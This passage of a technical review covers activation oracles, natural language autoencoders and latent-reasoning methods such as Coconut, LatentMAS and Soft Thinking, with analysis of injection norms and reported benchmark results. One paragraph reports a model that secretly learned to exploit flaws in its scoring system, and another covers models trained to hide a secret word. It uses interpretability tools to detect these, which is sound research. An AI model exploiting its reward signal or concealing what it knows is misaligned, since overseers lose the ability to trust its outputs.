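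A second test showed that placement still matters. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and an edited description pointed to "mouse" instead. When the difference was added at relative strengths of 0.5 or more, no completions ended in "rabbit", but some partly broke down, so fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction, at the original length, had no effect. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder worked at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme.

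### What normalisation discards

Oracles and natural language autoencoders both divide the activation by its norm, so neither can use information that only the norm carries. This loss may matter little for ordinary concepts, which Aparin and Gaintseva could recognise from a state's direction alone, but more for unusual states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activations in Gemma 3 27B with norms far above the typical range, and normalisation gives these the same length as any other activation.

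Losing the norm is more serious when the injected vector is the difference between two models' activations. The norm of that difference shows how much fine-tuning changed the model's state, but after normalisation the oracle receives small and large differences at the same strength. If fine-tuning had changed almost nothing, normalisation would enlarge the tiny difference, including any numerical noise, and the oracle might still describe it confidently. Experimenters can guard against this by reporting the original norm next to the description.

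### Doubling the injection strength

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, kept norm-matched addition but doubled its strength:

$$h' = h + 2\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The overall gain on the tests was small. The hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 79% to 85%. Better training questions improved the overall result more than any other single change.

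Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models normally spread their attention over many tokens, so a single placeholder needs extra strength to dominate the answer. Raising the relative strength from 1 to 2 should also help modestly for geometric reasons, because it increases the activation's share of the rescaled state by only about a quarter. The placeholder's share falls by more than that, but this does little harm because the placeholder is only a question mark.

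Bauer and colleagues also tried the autoencoder's method, replacing a token embedding with an activation at a fixed length. In Qwen3-8B, every such run did significantly worse than norm-matched addition. They did not run a formal comparison, and the methods differ in where the vector enters, whether it replaces the old state, and how long it is. Bauer and colleagues favour the entry point as the explanation, because states before and after the first layer have very little similarity in direction, while later layers change direction more gradually. But the autoencoder results show that training can overcome this problem, at least with much more computation and a suitable scale.

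### Text inversion

An oracle can receive an activation at a good scale and still give an answer that reveals little about the model's internal state. In text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the source text from the activation and answers from that text. Anyone with the text could then answer just as well without the activation. Karvonen and colleagues directly reward this reconstruction in training, because about 600,000 of their examples require the oracle to produce neighbouring words.

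A better injection strength can also make text inversion more accurate. Bauer and colleagues' hallucination score averages four tests. In one, the oracle must name the subject of a problem, and in another, the numbers in an arithmetic equation. It could get both answers from the reconstructed text. The score's rise from 79% to 85% is therefore good evidence that more information reached the oracle, but weaker evidence that the oracle learned more about the model's reasoning.

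Some tests make text inversion useless. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on activations from models that had learned a secret word in training and would hint at it but never name it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test with 20 secret words and four oracles. The word never appeared in the source text, so an oracle that relied on the text would answer wrongly. Without any activation, the oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

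Torrielli and colleagues compared the oracle's free answers with its answers when it had to choose among the 20 words. They also varied the injection strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value and checked whether the free answer stayed the same. The last column gives the probability that a random correct answer is more stable than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words | Stability separates right from wrong |
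|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.68 |

All four oracles did far better than text inversion would allow. The scale of the injected vectors cannot explain the gap between the first two columns, because the vectors were identical. The oracle had received the information, but in free answers it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead. For three of the oracles, answers that changed with the injection strength were more likely to be wrong, so repeating a question at several strengths is a useful check. This check fails on Gemma-2-9B, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

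The source layer also made a large difference. The oracle's accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. An experimenter who tried only the middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model did not represent its secret.

For ordinary text, Bauer and colleagues use activations from identical tokens that follow different passages, and check whether the oracle's answers differ. If they do, the oracle is recovering more than the tokens at the source position, but it could still be reconstructing the earlier passages. A stricter comparison uses a second model trained on the full text without any activations. In one early run, such a model did about as well as the oracle, though Bauer and colleagues are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

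Natural language autoencoders write descriptions of under 500 tokens, and many activations come from longer texts, so the descriptions cannot copy those texts in full. They sometimes quote sentences from the source text, and they also make false claims about it. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as the reconstructions improved.

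A model that describes activations can also produce the right answer from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder for a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The descriptions mentioned these flaws, although the autoencoder's training texts did not. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained this knowledge. Differences between layers provide some evidence that the activations mattered. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the flawed scoring system, while those trained on activations from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits that resulted from it, even though their verbalisers started from the same model.

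## Final hidden states reused as the next input

A model that reasons in writing turns its final hidden state into a single token at every step, then uses that token's embedding as its next input. Latent feedback skips the token and uses the hidden state itself. The verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder also receives an internal state in place of an embedding, but only once per description. Latent feedback makes this substitution at every step, so an unsuitable input can affect all later states.

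The reason to feed back a final hidden state instead of a token is that it can carry more information. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that one token carries about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers. The 40,960 bits are the hidden state's storage size, so they are an upper limit on the information later steps could use.

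### How Coconut trains a model to accept its own states

Hao and colleagues introduced this form of latent feedback in 2024 as Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". At a latent step, the model skips the choice of a token and sets

$$e_{t+1} = h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the final hidden state at position $t$ and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. After a fixed number of such steps, the model returns to writing text.

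An ordinary model has never received its own final states as inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. The model first learns to write out every reasoning step before the answer. In each later stage, latent steps replace more of the written steps, starting from the beginning, until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the latent states have no targets of their own. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for two logic tasks, the original training added one latent step per stage, up to six, across 50 passes through the data.

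Coconut's results depended on the task. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both Coconut scores to within one percentage point.

Part of the shortfall on GSM8K came from the training schedule. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* that later training stages made the model forget what it had learned in earlier ones. When they kept examples from the earlier stages in the training data, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to the 43.6% they measured for written reasoning. The model still received its raw final states, so most of the gap closed without any correction to their norm or direction.

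### Why an output state need not resemble an input

The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final state and that token's output vector. A final state therefore only needs to give the right tokens high scores, and it doesn't need to resemble an input embedding to do so.

Confident predictions require the final state or the output vectors to be long enough. Suppose they all had length 1. Every score would then lie between −1 and 1, so no token could be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the most likely token would have a probability below 0.01%.

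A final hidden state can also point in the wrong direction for an input. Many models learn separate matrices for input embeddings and output vectors (untied embeddings). *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in such models. The average cosine was 0.004 in Qwen3-8B and 0.006 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the two vectors are practically at right angles. Smaller models such as Qwen3-4B use one matrix for both. In these tied models, a final state that strongly predicts "cat" tends to point partly towards the input embedding of "cat".

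The final RMSNorm does not solve the length problem, because its learned gains can be large.

### Measured gaps

Monet-7B, which Wang and colleagues built from the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uses latent feedback to represent intermediate visual evidence. Miao and colleagues found that the states it feeds back, measured after the final RMSNorm, had norms about 4.7 times those of the image embeddings the model receives and about 290 times those of its text embeddings. The final RMSNorm's vector of 3,584 gains has a norm of 240.7, so a typical gain is about 4. A state whose entries all had the same magnitude would leave this step with a norm of exactly 240.7, whatever its norm before.

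*Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap in a product recommender based on Qwen3-1.7B. Its final states had an average norm of about 45, compared with about 3 for its input embeddings.

### What rescaling gained

Miao and colleagues tested the effect of the norm by rescaling Monet's reused states to match the norm of the question's image embeddings, without retraining. Accuracy rose from 70.75% to 71.63% on HRBench4K, a set of questions about details in high-resolution images, and from 61.30% to 63.30% on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images.

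The gains of 0.88 points on the 800 questions of HRBench4K and 2.00 points on the usual 1,000-question MathVista test amount to 7 and 20 more correct answers. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. Comparing the two versions on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions on which they differ add uncertainty. If $m$ answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain is about $\sqrt{m}$ answers. The gain of 20 would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than 100 answers changed, and the gain of 7 only if no more than 12 did. The MathVista gain may well be real, but the HRBench4K gain is too small to distinguish from chance without knowing how many answers changed.

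Rescaling also recovered only 2 of the 7.2 points that Monet's training had taken off the original Qwen model's MathVista score of 68.5%. The training data seem to have mattered more. A model that used a learned output head for its latent states scored 62.7% when trained on Monet's data and 68.6% when trained with the same recipe on the smaller dataset that Miao and colleagues had built.

Monet's latent states take the place of image embeddings, so the relevant mismatch is the 4.7-fold gap with image embeddings, not the 290-fold gap with text embeddings. This makes the gain of only two points less surprising. States rescaled to the norm of image embeddings are still roughly 60 times as long as text embeddings, but the model handles image embeddings of that length in normal use.

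Like any overlong state, Monet's latent inputs change direction less when the model adds sublayer outputs to them. For example, an early output half as long as an image embedding, and at right angles to the state it is added to, would rotate an image embedding by 27 degrees but a state 4.7 times as long by only 6 degrees. However, Monet was trained with long states, so its layers could have learned to compensate, either by producing longer outputs at those positions or by working with states that the early layers barely change.

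Rescaling Monet's states after training therefore gives the model inputs with a norm it was not trained on. The test measures the effect of rescaling after the model has adapted to the mismatch, which could have done more harm before the model adapted. Measuring that initial harm would require training two models that differ only in whether they rescale the states.

Training doesn't always compensate for the mismatch. Su and colleagues required every latent state to predict the first part of the recommended product's code. With this requirement and raw feedback, training diverged in the first pass through the data. Replacing each state with a weighted average of learned embeddings made training stable. They argue that rescaling the states would not have been enough because it leaves their direction unchanged, but they give no results for rescaling. Coconut, which does not have this kind of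 requirement at each latent step, trains successfully with raw states.

### The PCA head in GAP

Miao and colleagues built their own method, GAP, to correct direction as well as length. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to a large set of image embeddings. A small network, the latent head, then converts each normalised final state into coefficients $c$ for these directions, and the next input is

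$$\hat v = \mu + P c$$

where $\mu$ is the average image embedding and the columns of $P$ are 629 PCA directions. These cover 95% of the variance of the embeddings, which have 3,584 dimensions. During training, an additional image shows the visual evidence for an intermediate step, and the head learns to minimise the squared distance between $\hat v$ and that image's embedding.

The input always equals the average along the other 2,955 dimensions, whatever coefficients the head produces. It can still be off-distribution, because the head may output combinations of coefficients that real images never produce.

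The ablations separate the effect of the PCA head from that of selective supervision, which trains latent steps only on questions that the original model got wrong all eight times it tried. The last column averages the MathVista score and two scores from another mathematics test.

| Model | HRBench4K | MathVista | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.13 | 68.50 | 52.62 |
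| Monet-7B | 70.75 | 61.30 | 47.99 |
| Unconstrained head | 71.38 | 68.60 | 49.15 |
| Unconstrained head, selective supervision | 71.88 | 68.90 | 50.05 |
| PCA head | 72.25 | 70.20 | 52.48 |
| PCA head, selective supervision (GAP) | 73.25 | 71.00 | 53.97 |

The PCA head raised the reasoning average by 3.3 points without selective supervision and by 3.9 points with it. Only the combination of the two did better than the original model.

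It is less clear that keeping the input within the natural directions caused the improvement. When Miao and colleagues used 629 directions, the average over three tests was 1.7 points above that of the unconstrained head, but with 265 or 381 directions it was only 0.1 or 0.2 points above. A smaller set confines the inputs more tightly but also loses more visual detail, so these two effects may have cancelled out. The comparison also does not separate the effect of direction from that of length, because the head determines both.

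GAP's latent inputs did carry useful information. The table shows what happened when Miao and colleagues changed them in the finished model.

| Latent inputs | HRBench4K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25 | 69.40 |
| Random coefficients, same norm matching | 70.38 | 69.00 |
| Predicted coefficients | 73.25 | 71.00 |

The noise lay within the same 629 directions and went through the same norm matching, so it is a better control than a uniformly random vector. The model did slightly worse with this noise than with no latent inputs. But about half of GAP's advantage over the original Qwen model remained without latent inputs, so training on these examples improved the model in other ways too.

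### Realignment by least squares

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentMAS, which uses latent feedback without any training. Several copies of a model take roles such as planner, critic and solver. Each copy produces a series of latent states and passes on its stored attention keys and values, so the next copy can attend to them without reading any text. Only the last copy writes an answer. Because the models keep their original weights, they cannot adapt to unsuitable inputs, so the correction has to come from outside the models.

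Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' input embeddings, and $U$ the matrix whose rows are their output vectors. Zou, Qiu and colleagues look for a matrix $W_a$ that turns each token's output vector into its input embedding as nearly as possible:

$$\min_{W_a}\ \lVert U W_a - E\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$U^{\top}(U W_a - E) = 0$$

and solving for $W_a$, with a small $\lambda$ for numerical stability, gives

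$$W_a = (U^{\top} U + \lambda I)^{-1}\, U^{\top} E$$

The next input is $hW_a$, scaled to the norm of an embedding. The reasoning is that a final state resembles a weighted sum of output vectors. If $W_a$ converts each output vector into the matching input embedding, it converts the sum into a sum of those embeddings with the same weights.

A model with two tokens shows what this corrects that rescaling does not. Suppose "cat" has the output vector (2, 0) and the input embedding (0, 1), while "dog" has (0, 2) and (1, 0). The final state (6, 2) favours "cat". Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.95, 0.32), which has the right length but nearly coincides with the input embedding of "dog". Here the least-squares solution is

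$$W_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (6, 2) into (1, 3). Rescaled, this is (0.32, 0.95), close to the embedding of "cat".

The fit is exact here because the example has only as many tokens as dimensions. A real vocabulary has many times more tokens than dimensions, so one matrix may not fit them all. If the embeddings are tied, $U$ equals $E$, so $W_a$ is almost exactly the identity matrix and only the rescaling changes the hidden state appreciably.

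Zou, Qiu and colleagues report that realignment raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks. In their plots, the raw final states lay far from the input embeddings, and the realigned states lay among them.

### Later tests of realignment

Yang and colleagues measured how well the matrix fits. In Qwen3-8B, which is untied, the error was 0.919 times the size of $E$, the matrix of input embeddings. A matrix of zeros would give a ratio of 1, so the fit accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the input embeddings. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounts for about 12%. In the tied models, the error was negligible.

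They then ran LatentMAS on seven tests, with 20 latent steps for every copy except the last. Their baseline kept all the role prompts but left out the latent steps. The table gives average accuracy.

| Latent inputs | Qwen3-4B (tied) | Qwen3-8B (untied) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| Realigned and rescaled | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| Only rescaled | 73.69% | 81.47% |
| Zero vectors | 78.93% | 82.59% |
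| Random vectors of the same length | 43.18% | 81.43% |

Realignment, which was meant to correct the mismatch, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, and leaving it out restored the baseline. Most of the loss was in programming, where invalid answers on one test of 378 problems rose from 35 to 207. Accuracy on GSM8K did not fall.

In the larger model, random vectors and zeros did as well as states that were only rescaled. The apparent success of rescaling could therefore mean that the model tolerates these states without getting anything useful from them. When Yang and colleagues passed random vectors through the realignment matrix, accuracy fell to 76.5%. A poorly fitting matrix may mainly reproduce what all embeddings have in common, which would give many different states a similar and misleading direction.

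In the tied 4-billion-parameter model, the matrix made almost no difference, as the derivation predicts. But accuracy still fell with more latent steps, from 79.5% after one to 64.3% after 80. These inputs had the length of ordinary embeddings, and their directions came from a matrix used for both input and output, so matching length and vocabulary did not prevent the decline. One possible reason is that later states carry less information about the question. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a science question's subfield from the planner's states. Going from one state to 20 raised the score from 46 to 50 with written reasoning but lowered it from 44 to 26 with latent reasoning. The 20 states include the first, so the information was still there, but the later latent states made it harder for the classifier to use.

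These results conflict with the gain Zou, Qiu and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues rescaled the states both with and without the matrix. If Zou, Qiu and colleagues did not rescale the unaligned states in their comparison, their gain could have come from correcting the length. The two studies also used different settings, and Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison with only one random seed.

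### Do models use Coconut's latent states?

Zhang and colleagues used three PCA dimensions to plot Coconut's latent states in Llama 3 8B alongside the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The states lay far from the embeddings, both with and without Coconut training. A plot like this cannot show why, because greater length alone would separate the states from the embeddings even if their directions matched. It also does not show that the states are meaningless, since a trained model can learn to use vectors unlike any word embedding, as activation oracles do with states from middle layers.

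Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by swapping the latent states, or the written reasoning steps, between questions from the knowledge test MMLU.

| Model | Written reasoning, before and after | Latent states, before and after | Answers changed, written | Answers changed, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
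| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Each exchanged state was a typical latent state from a different question, so the exchange changed the content of the input without making it more unusual. The models evidently made little use of that content. However, they were trained in latent reasoning on a set of logic problems and may never have learned to use it for MMLU.

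Cui and colleagues added noise to the latent inputs of Coconut models and tested them on the kinds of task they had trained for. The noise had more than 100 times the norm of the inputs, so almost nothing of the original input remained after normalisation. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on ProsQA was 99.4% with and without noise, while on GSM8K it fell from 37.0% to 20.6%. In GPT-2, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 89.0% on ProsQA and from 34.1% to 3.8% on GSM8K. Removing the latent steps also made almost no difference on ProsQA.

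If the models ignored latent states on ProsQA because the vectors differed from their usual inputs, they should have ignored them on GSM8K too. A better explanation is that ProsQA's repetitive puzzles let a model get the answer directly from the question, and Coconut's training, which rewards only the remaining text, does not prevent this. CoLaR also trains each latent state to match an average of several token representations, and its accuracy on ProsQA fell to near chance when Cui and colleagues added the noise. Models can therefore learn to depend on latent states for this task if training gives those states specific content.

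In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between tasks with a milder intervention. They set one of six latent states to zero in Coconut and in a related method, CODI. This changed roughly 10% to 20% or more of GSM8K answers in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. As with other zero ablations, some of these changes may come from feeding the model an unnatural zero vector rather than from removing the state's content.

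Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained it on multiple-choice questions where C was the right answer about 75% of the time. After this training, about 70% of its wrong answers on balanced questions were C, compared with about 30% after balanced training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have had the same effect, but they did not test it.

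If a model takes a shortcut and answers without using the latent states it receives as input, correcting their length and direction cannot improve its answers.

### Normalising the final state twice

Common software libraries return a list of hidden states, one per layer, in which the last entry has already gone through the final normalisation. An experimenter who treats it like the others and normalises it again gets a different vector. With gains $g$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the two versions are

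$$N(h) = \frac{g \odot h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad N(N(h)) = \frac{g \odot g \odot h}{\mathrm{RMS}(g \odot h)}$$

The second normalisation applies the gains again. If all gains were equal, the direction would stay the same. Otherwise, coordinates with large gains become too large relative to the others. Suppose $h = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, 4)$. Normalised once, the state is (1, 4), so a token with the output vector (6, 1) scores 10 and one with (1, 2) scores 9. Normalised twice, the state is about (0.34, 5.49), and the scores are about 7.5 and 11.3, so the second token now ranks higher.

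Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe this error in an earlier version of their work. They study factual questions that a model answers wrongly even though a decoder can find the right answer in its intermediate states. To check their correction, they computed next-token scores from the extracted states and compared the top token with the model's own on 50 prompts per model. The tokens matched in 96% to 100% of cases with one normalisation, but in only 16% to 88% with two.

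In Qwen2.5-3B, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.956 when the state was normalised twice, although the top token was right only 16% of the time. The correlation would not have revealed the problem because it is taken over the whole vocabulary and depends mostly on the many tokens that have no chance of coming first.

The error affected one of the paper's main conclusions. In one experiment, Ruscio and Thompson raised the final state's component along the right answer's output vector to the level typical of successful answers. In the earlier version of the paper, this almost never made the right token rank first in Qwen2.5-3B, and Ruscio and Thompson divided models into two types partly because of such results. In the corrected version, it worked for 90.7% of the failures, and they withdrew the division. They also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so they do not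 attribute the whole difference to the double normalisation.

Leaving out the final normalisation can also distort results. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares readouts from the last block of the language model T5 before and after normalisation. Applying the normalisation once raised the recovery score by 38 points, although the underlying state was the same.

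In latent feedback, either mistake changes both the length and direction of the next input, so norm matching would hide the wrong length without fixing the direction. An experimenter can catch both mistakes by multiplying the extracted state by the output matrix and checking that the top token matches the model's prediction.

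## Soft tokens made by averaging embeddings

A final hidden state makes a poor input partly because the model uses it only to score tokens. Soft Thinking doesn't feed that state back. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, let the model turn the state into next-token probabilities as usual, then use these to average the input embeddings:

$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $e_i$ is its input embedding. The average $\tilde e$ is a soft token. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.6 and "thirty" 0.4, the next input is 60% of one embedding plus 40% of the other. The sum contains only input embeddings, so even a model with separate input and output matrices needs no realignment. The model uses soft tokens while it reasons and writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

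Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open reasoning models without training them further. In QwQ-32B, average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, and correct solutions became 11.6% shorter. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 76.88% to 83.33%, or about two more problems. The reported scores come from the best of several stopping rules.

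### Inside the convex hull

An average whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three embeddings, this is the triangle with the embeddings at its corners. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that a soft token therefore stays within the model's input space, which should reduce the problem of off-distribution inputs.

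Ordinary training uses only the corners of the triangle, so a point in the middle can be as unfamiliar to the model as one outside it. Zhang and colleagues accept that soft tokens are off-distribution, and they found that the model could start repeating itself until it reached the length limit. They added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning when the entropy of the probabilities stays low for a set number of steps. Without this rule, QwQ-32B using soft tokens scored 73.33% on AIME 2024, slightly worse than with ordinary reasoning.

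Averaging also shortens vectors. If $k$ embeddings have the same length $L$ and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length $\sqrt{k}\,L$, so their average has length

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,L}{k} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is 0.71 of the original length for two embeddings and 0.5 for four. With unequal weights, the factor is $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$.

The embeddings of competing tokens are usually less than a right angle apart. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) measured average cosines of 0.45 to 0.75 between the embeddings of the three most likely tokens in four models. The table therefore includes a cosine of 0.5 as well as right angles. It shows the length of the averaged embedding relative to a single embedding, and the angle between the averaged embedding and the top token's embedding, or any of the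 tokens' embeddings if the weights are equal.

| Weights | Length, right angles | Angle, right angles | Length, cosine 0.5 | Angle, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95 | 3° | 0.98 | 3° |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.72 | 34° | 0.87 | 23° |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.87 | 30° |
| Four of 0.25 | 0.50 | 60° | 0.79 | 38° |

Sublayer outputs turn a short vector more than a long one, so the model overwrites an even mixture faster than it overwrites a word.

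A 95/5 mixture, by contrast, is almost identical to its top token's embedding. Zhang and colleagues' settings make such mixtures common. Their temperature of 0.6 sharpens the probabilities, turning an 80/20 split into about 91/9. They also drop the remaining tokens once the most likely ones reach 95% of the total probability. If the top token alone reaches 95%, the soft token is that token's embedding.

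### Models mostly follow the top token

Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. They compared the model's next prediction after a soft token with its predictions after the top-ranked token alone and after the second-ranked token alone. The soft token mostly led to nearly the same prediction as the top-ranked token, but its prediction often differed from the second-ranked token's by almost as much as the measure allows.

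If most soft tokens are close to their top token, this result would appear no matter how the model handled real mixtures. A second test by Wu and colleagues is more informative. They chose steps where the two tokens led to different predictions, and set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the states at each layer, to list the ten most likely tokens for the mixture and the five most likely for each token alone.

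Over the first two or three layers, the mixture's list increasingly overlapped with both of the others. After that, its overlap with the 0.6 token's list kept growing until it was complete, while its overlap with the 0.4 token's list shrank. The mixture's list had room for both sets of five, so lack of space does not explain why the second overlap shrank.

Activation plateaus may explain part of this. If two embeddings are at right angles, a 60/40 mixture lies 34 degrees from the first and 56 degrees from the second. If each embedding in QwQ had a plateau reaching about 40 degrees, like those Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small, the mixture would lie only on the first token's plateau. This is a guess, because their tests used random directions in a much smaller model.

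If every step follows the top token, Soft Thinking should resemble greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. Wu and colleagues found that the top tokens of soft reasoning overlapped more with greedily decoded text than ordinary sampled reasoning did. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Sampling | Greedy | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
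|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 72.13% | 79.55% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% | 83.04% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% | 83.41% |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling in all three models. To restore randomness, Wu and colleagues added a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each log probability before computing the weights:

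$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more of the weight on one token. The token with the largest weight is an exact random sample from the model's probabilities. Since the model mostly follows that token, much of the recovery probably comes from ordinary sampling. The remaining advantage over ordinary sampling is 0.4 to 1.1 points.

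### How unusual are the inputs?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested what a single soft token contributes. At every 50th step of soft reasoning, they ran the model once with the soft token and once with its top token, leaving all earlier soft tokens in place. This measures the immediate effect of one swap, not the cumulative effect of many small differences.

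The swap changed little. The hidden states with and without it had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. In QwQ-32B, the KL divergence between the logit-lens predictions was at most about 0.1 and fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers. The middle-layer value is weak evidence by itself, because predictions there are very spread out and two nearly flat distributions are always close. The main curves also come from only five selected problems, but in a 70-billion-parameter model, the divergence stayed near zero from layer 20 onward across all 30 AIME problems.

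The soft tokens were often close to single tokens, so the swap changed the input very little. The weights in QwQ's soft tokens had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 95/5 mixture. In Qwen2-1.5B the average was 0.10, about that of a 98/2 mixture. However, QwQ's average would be about the same if a quarter of its soft tokens were even two-way splits and the rest were single tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the steps where the swap mattered most and found that the competing tokens were often punctuation or words with no important difference for the problem, and mixtures of such tokens do not represent separate lines of reasoning.

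Averaging token embeddings with equal weights moves the input away from ordinary embeddings at every step. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave QwQ an equal average of the three most likely tokens, it still scored 93.97% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.08% for ordinary reasoning, but its answers were about 25% longer. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the top five tokens equally, accuracy fell to 6.66% on AIME 2024 and 7.49% on a programming test, and most runs apparently continued to the length limit.

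These controls change the content of the input as well as its geometry. If the model assigns 99% probability to a digit, an equal average of five tokens gives 80% of the weight to the wrong ones, so the collapse can't be attributed to unfamiliar vectors alone. The MATH500 score also suggests that QwQ tolerates quite unfamiliar vectors.

Soft Thinking probably works without training mainly because its inputs are rarely far from an ordinary embedding. That also limits what it can add. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the AIME test with QwQ and Cold Stop, soft reasoning scored 75.83% to 76.25%, compared with 77.29% for ordinary reasoning, and used 7% to 12% fewer tokens. They reproduced the earlier reduction in tokens but not the gain in accuracy.

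The transformer design does not rule out following several options at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch with Coconut-style feedback, and these models kept probability on more than one next step.

### Mixing candidates with a mask

Diffusion language models make greater use of soft tokens. They start with a mask token at every position of the answer and fill in several positions at each step. Because they predict these positions separately, they can combine incompatible words. For example, a model asked to name either Harry Potter or Star Wars might produce "Harry Wars".

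A soft token can carry the current candidates into the next step at positions the model has not yet filled. The usual recipe mixes their average $m$ with the mask embedding:

$$e_{\text{soft}} = (1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{mask}} + \lambda\, m, \qquad m = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

These inputs can't stay close to an ordinary embedding, because $m$ and the mask embedding point in very different directions. Kawamura and colleagues measured an average angle of 89.4 degrees between them in LLaDA-8B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture covered 59.9% of this angle instead of half, and was only 0.863 times as long as the mask embedding.

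The longer vector has more influence on the mixture's direction. A rotation of 59.9% implies that $m$ was about 1.35 times as long as the mask embedding. Averaging dissimilar candidates shortens $m$, so the same $\lambda$ rotates the mixture less at an uncertain position than at a confident one.

Kawamura and colleagues therefore rotate the mask embedding towards $m$ by a fixed share of the angle $\theta$ between them and keep its length:

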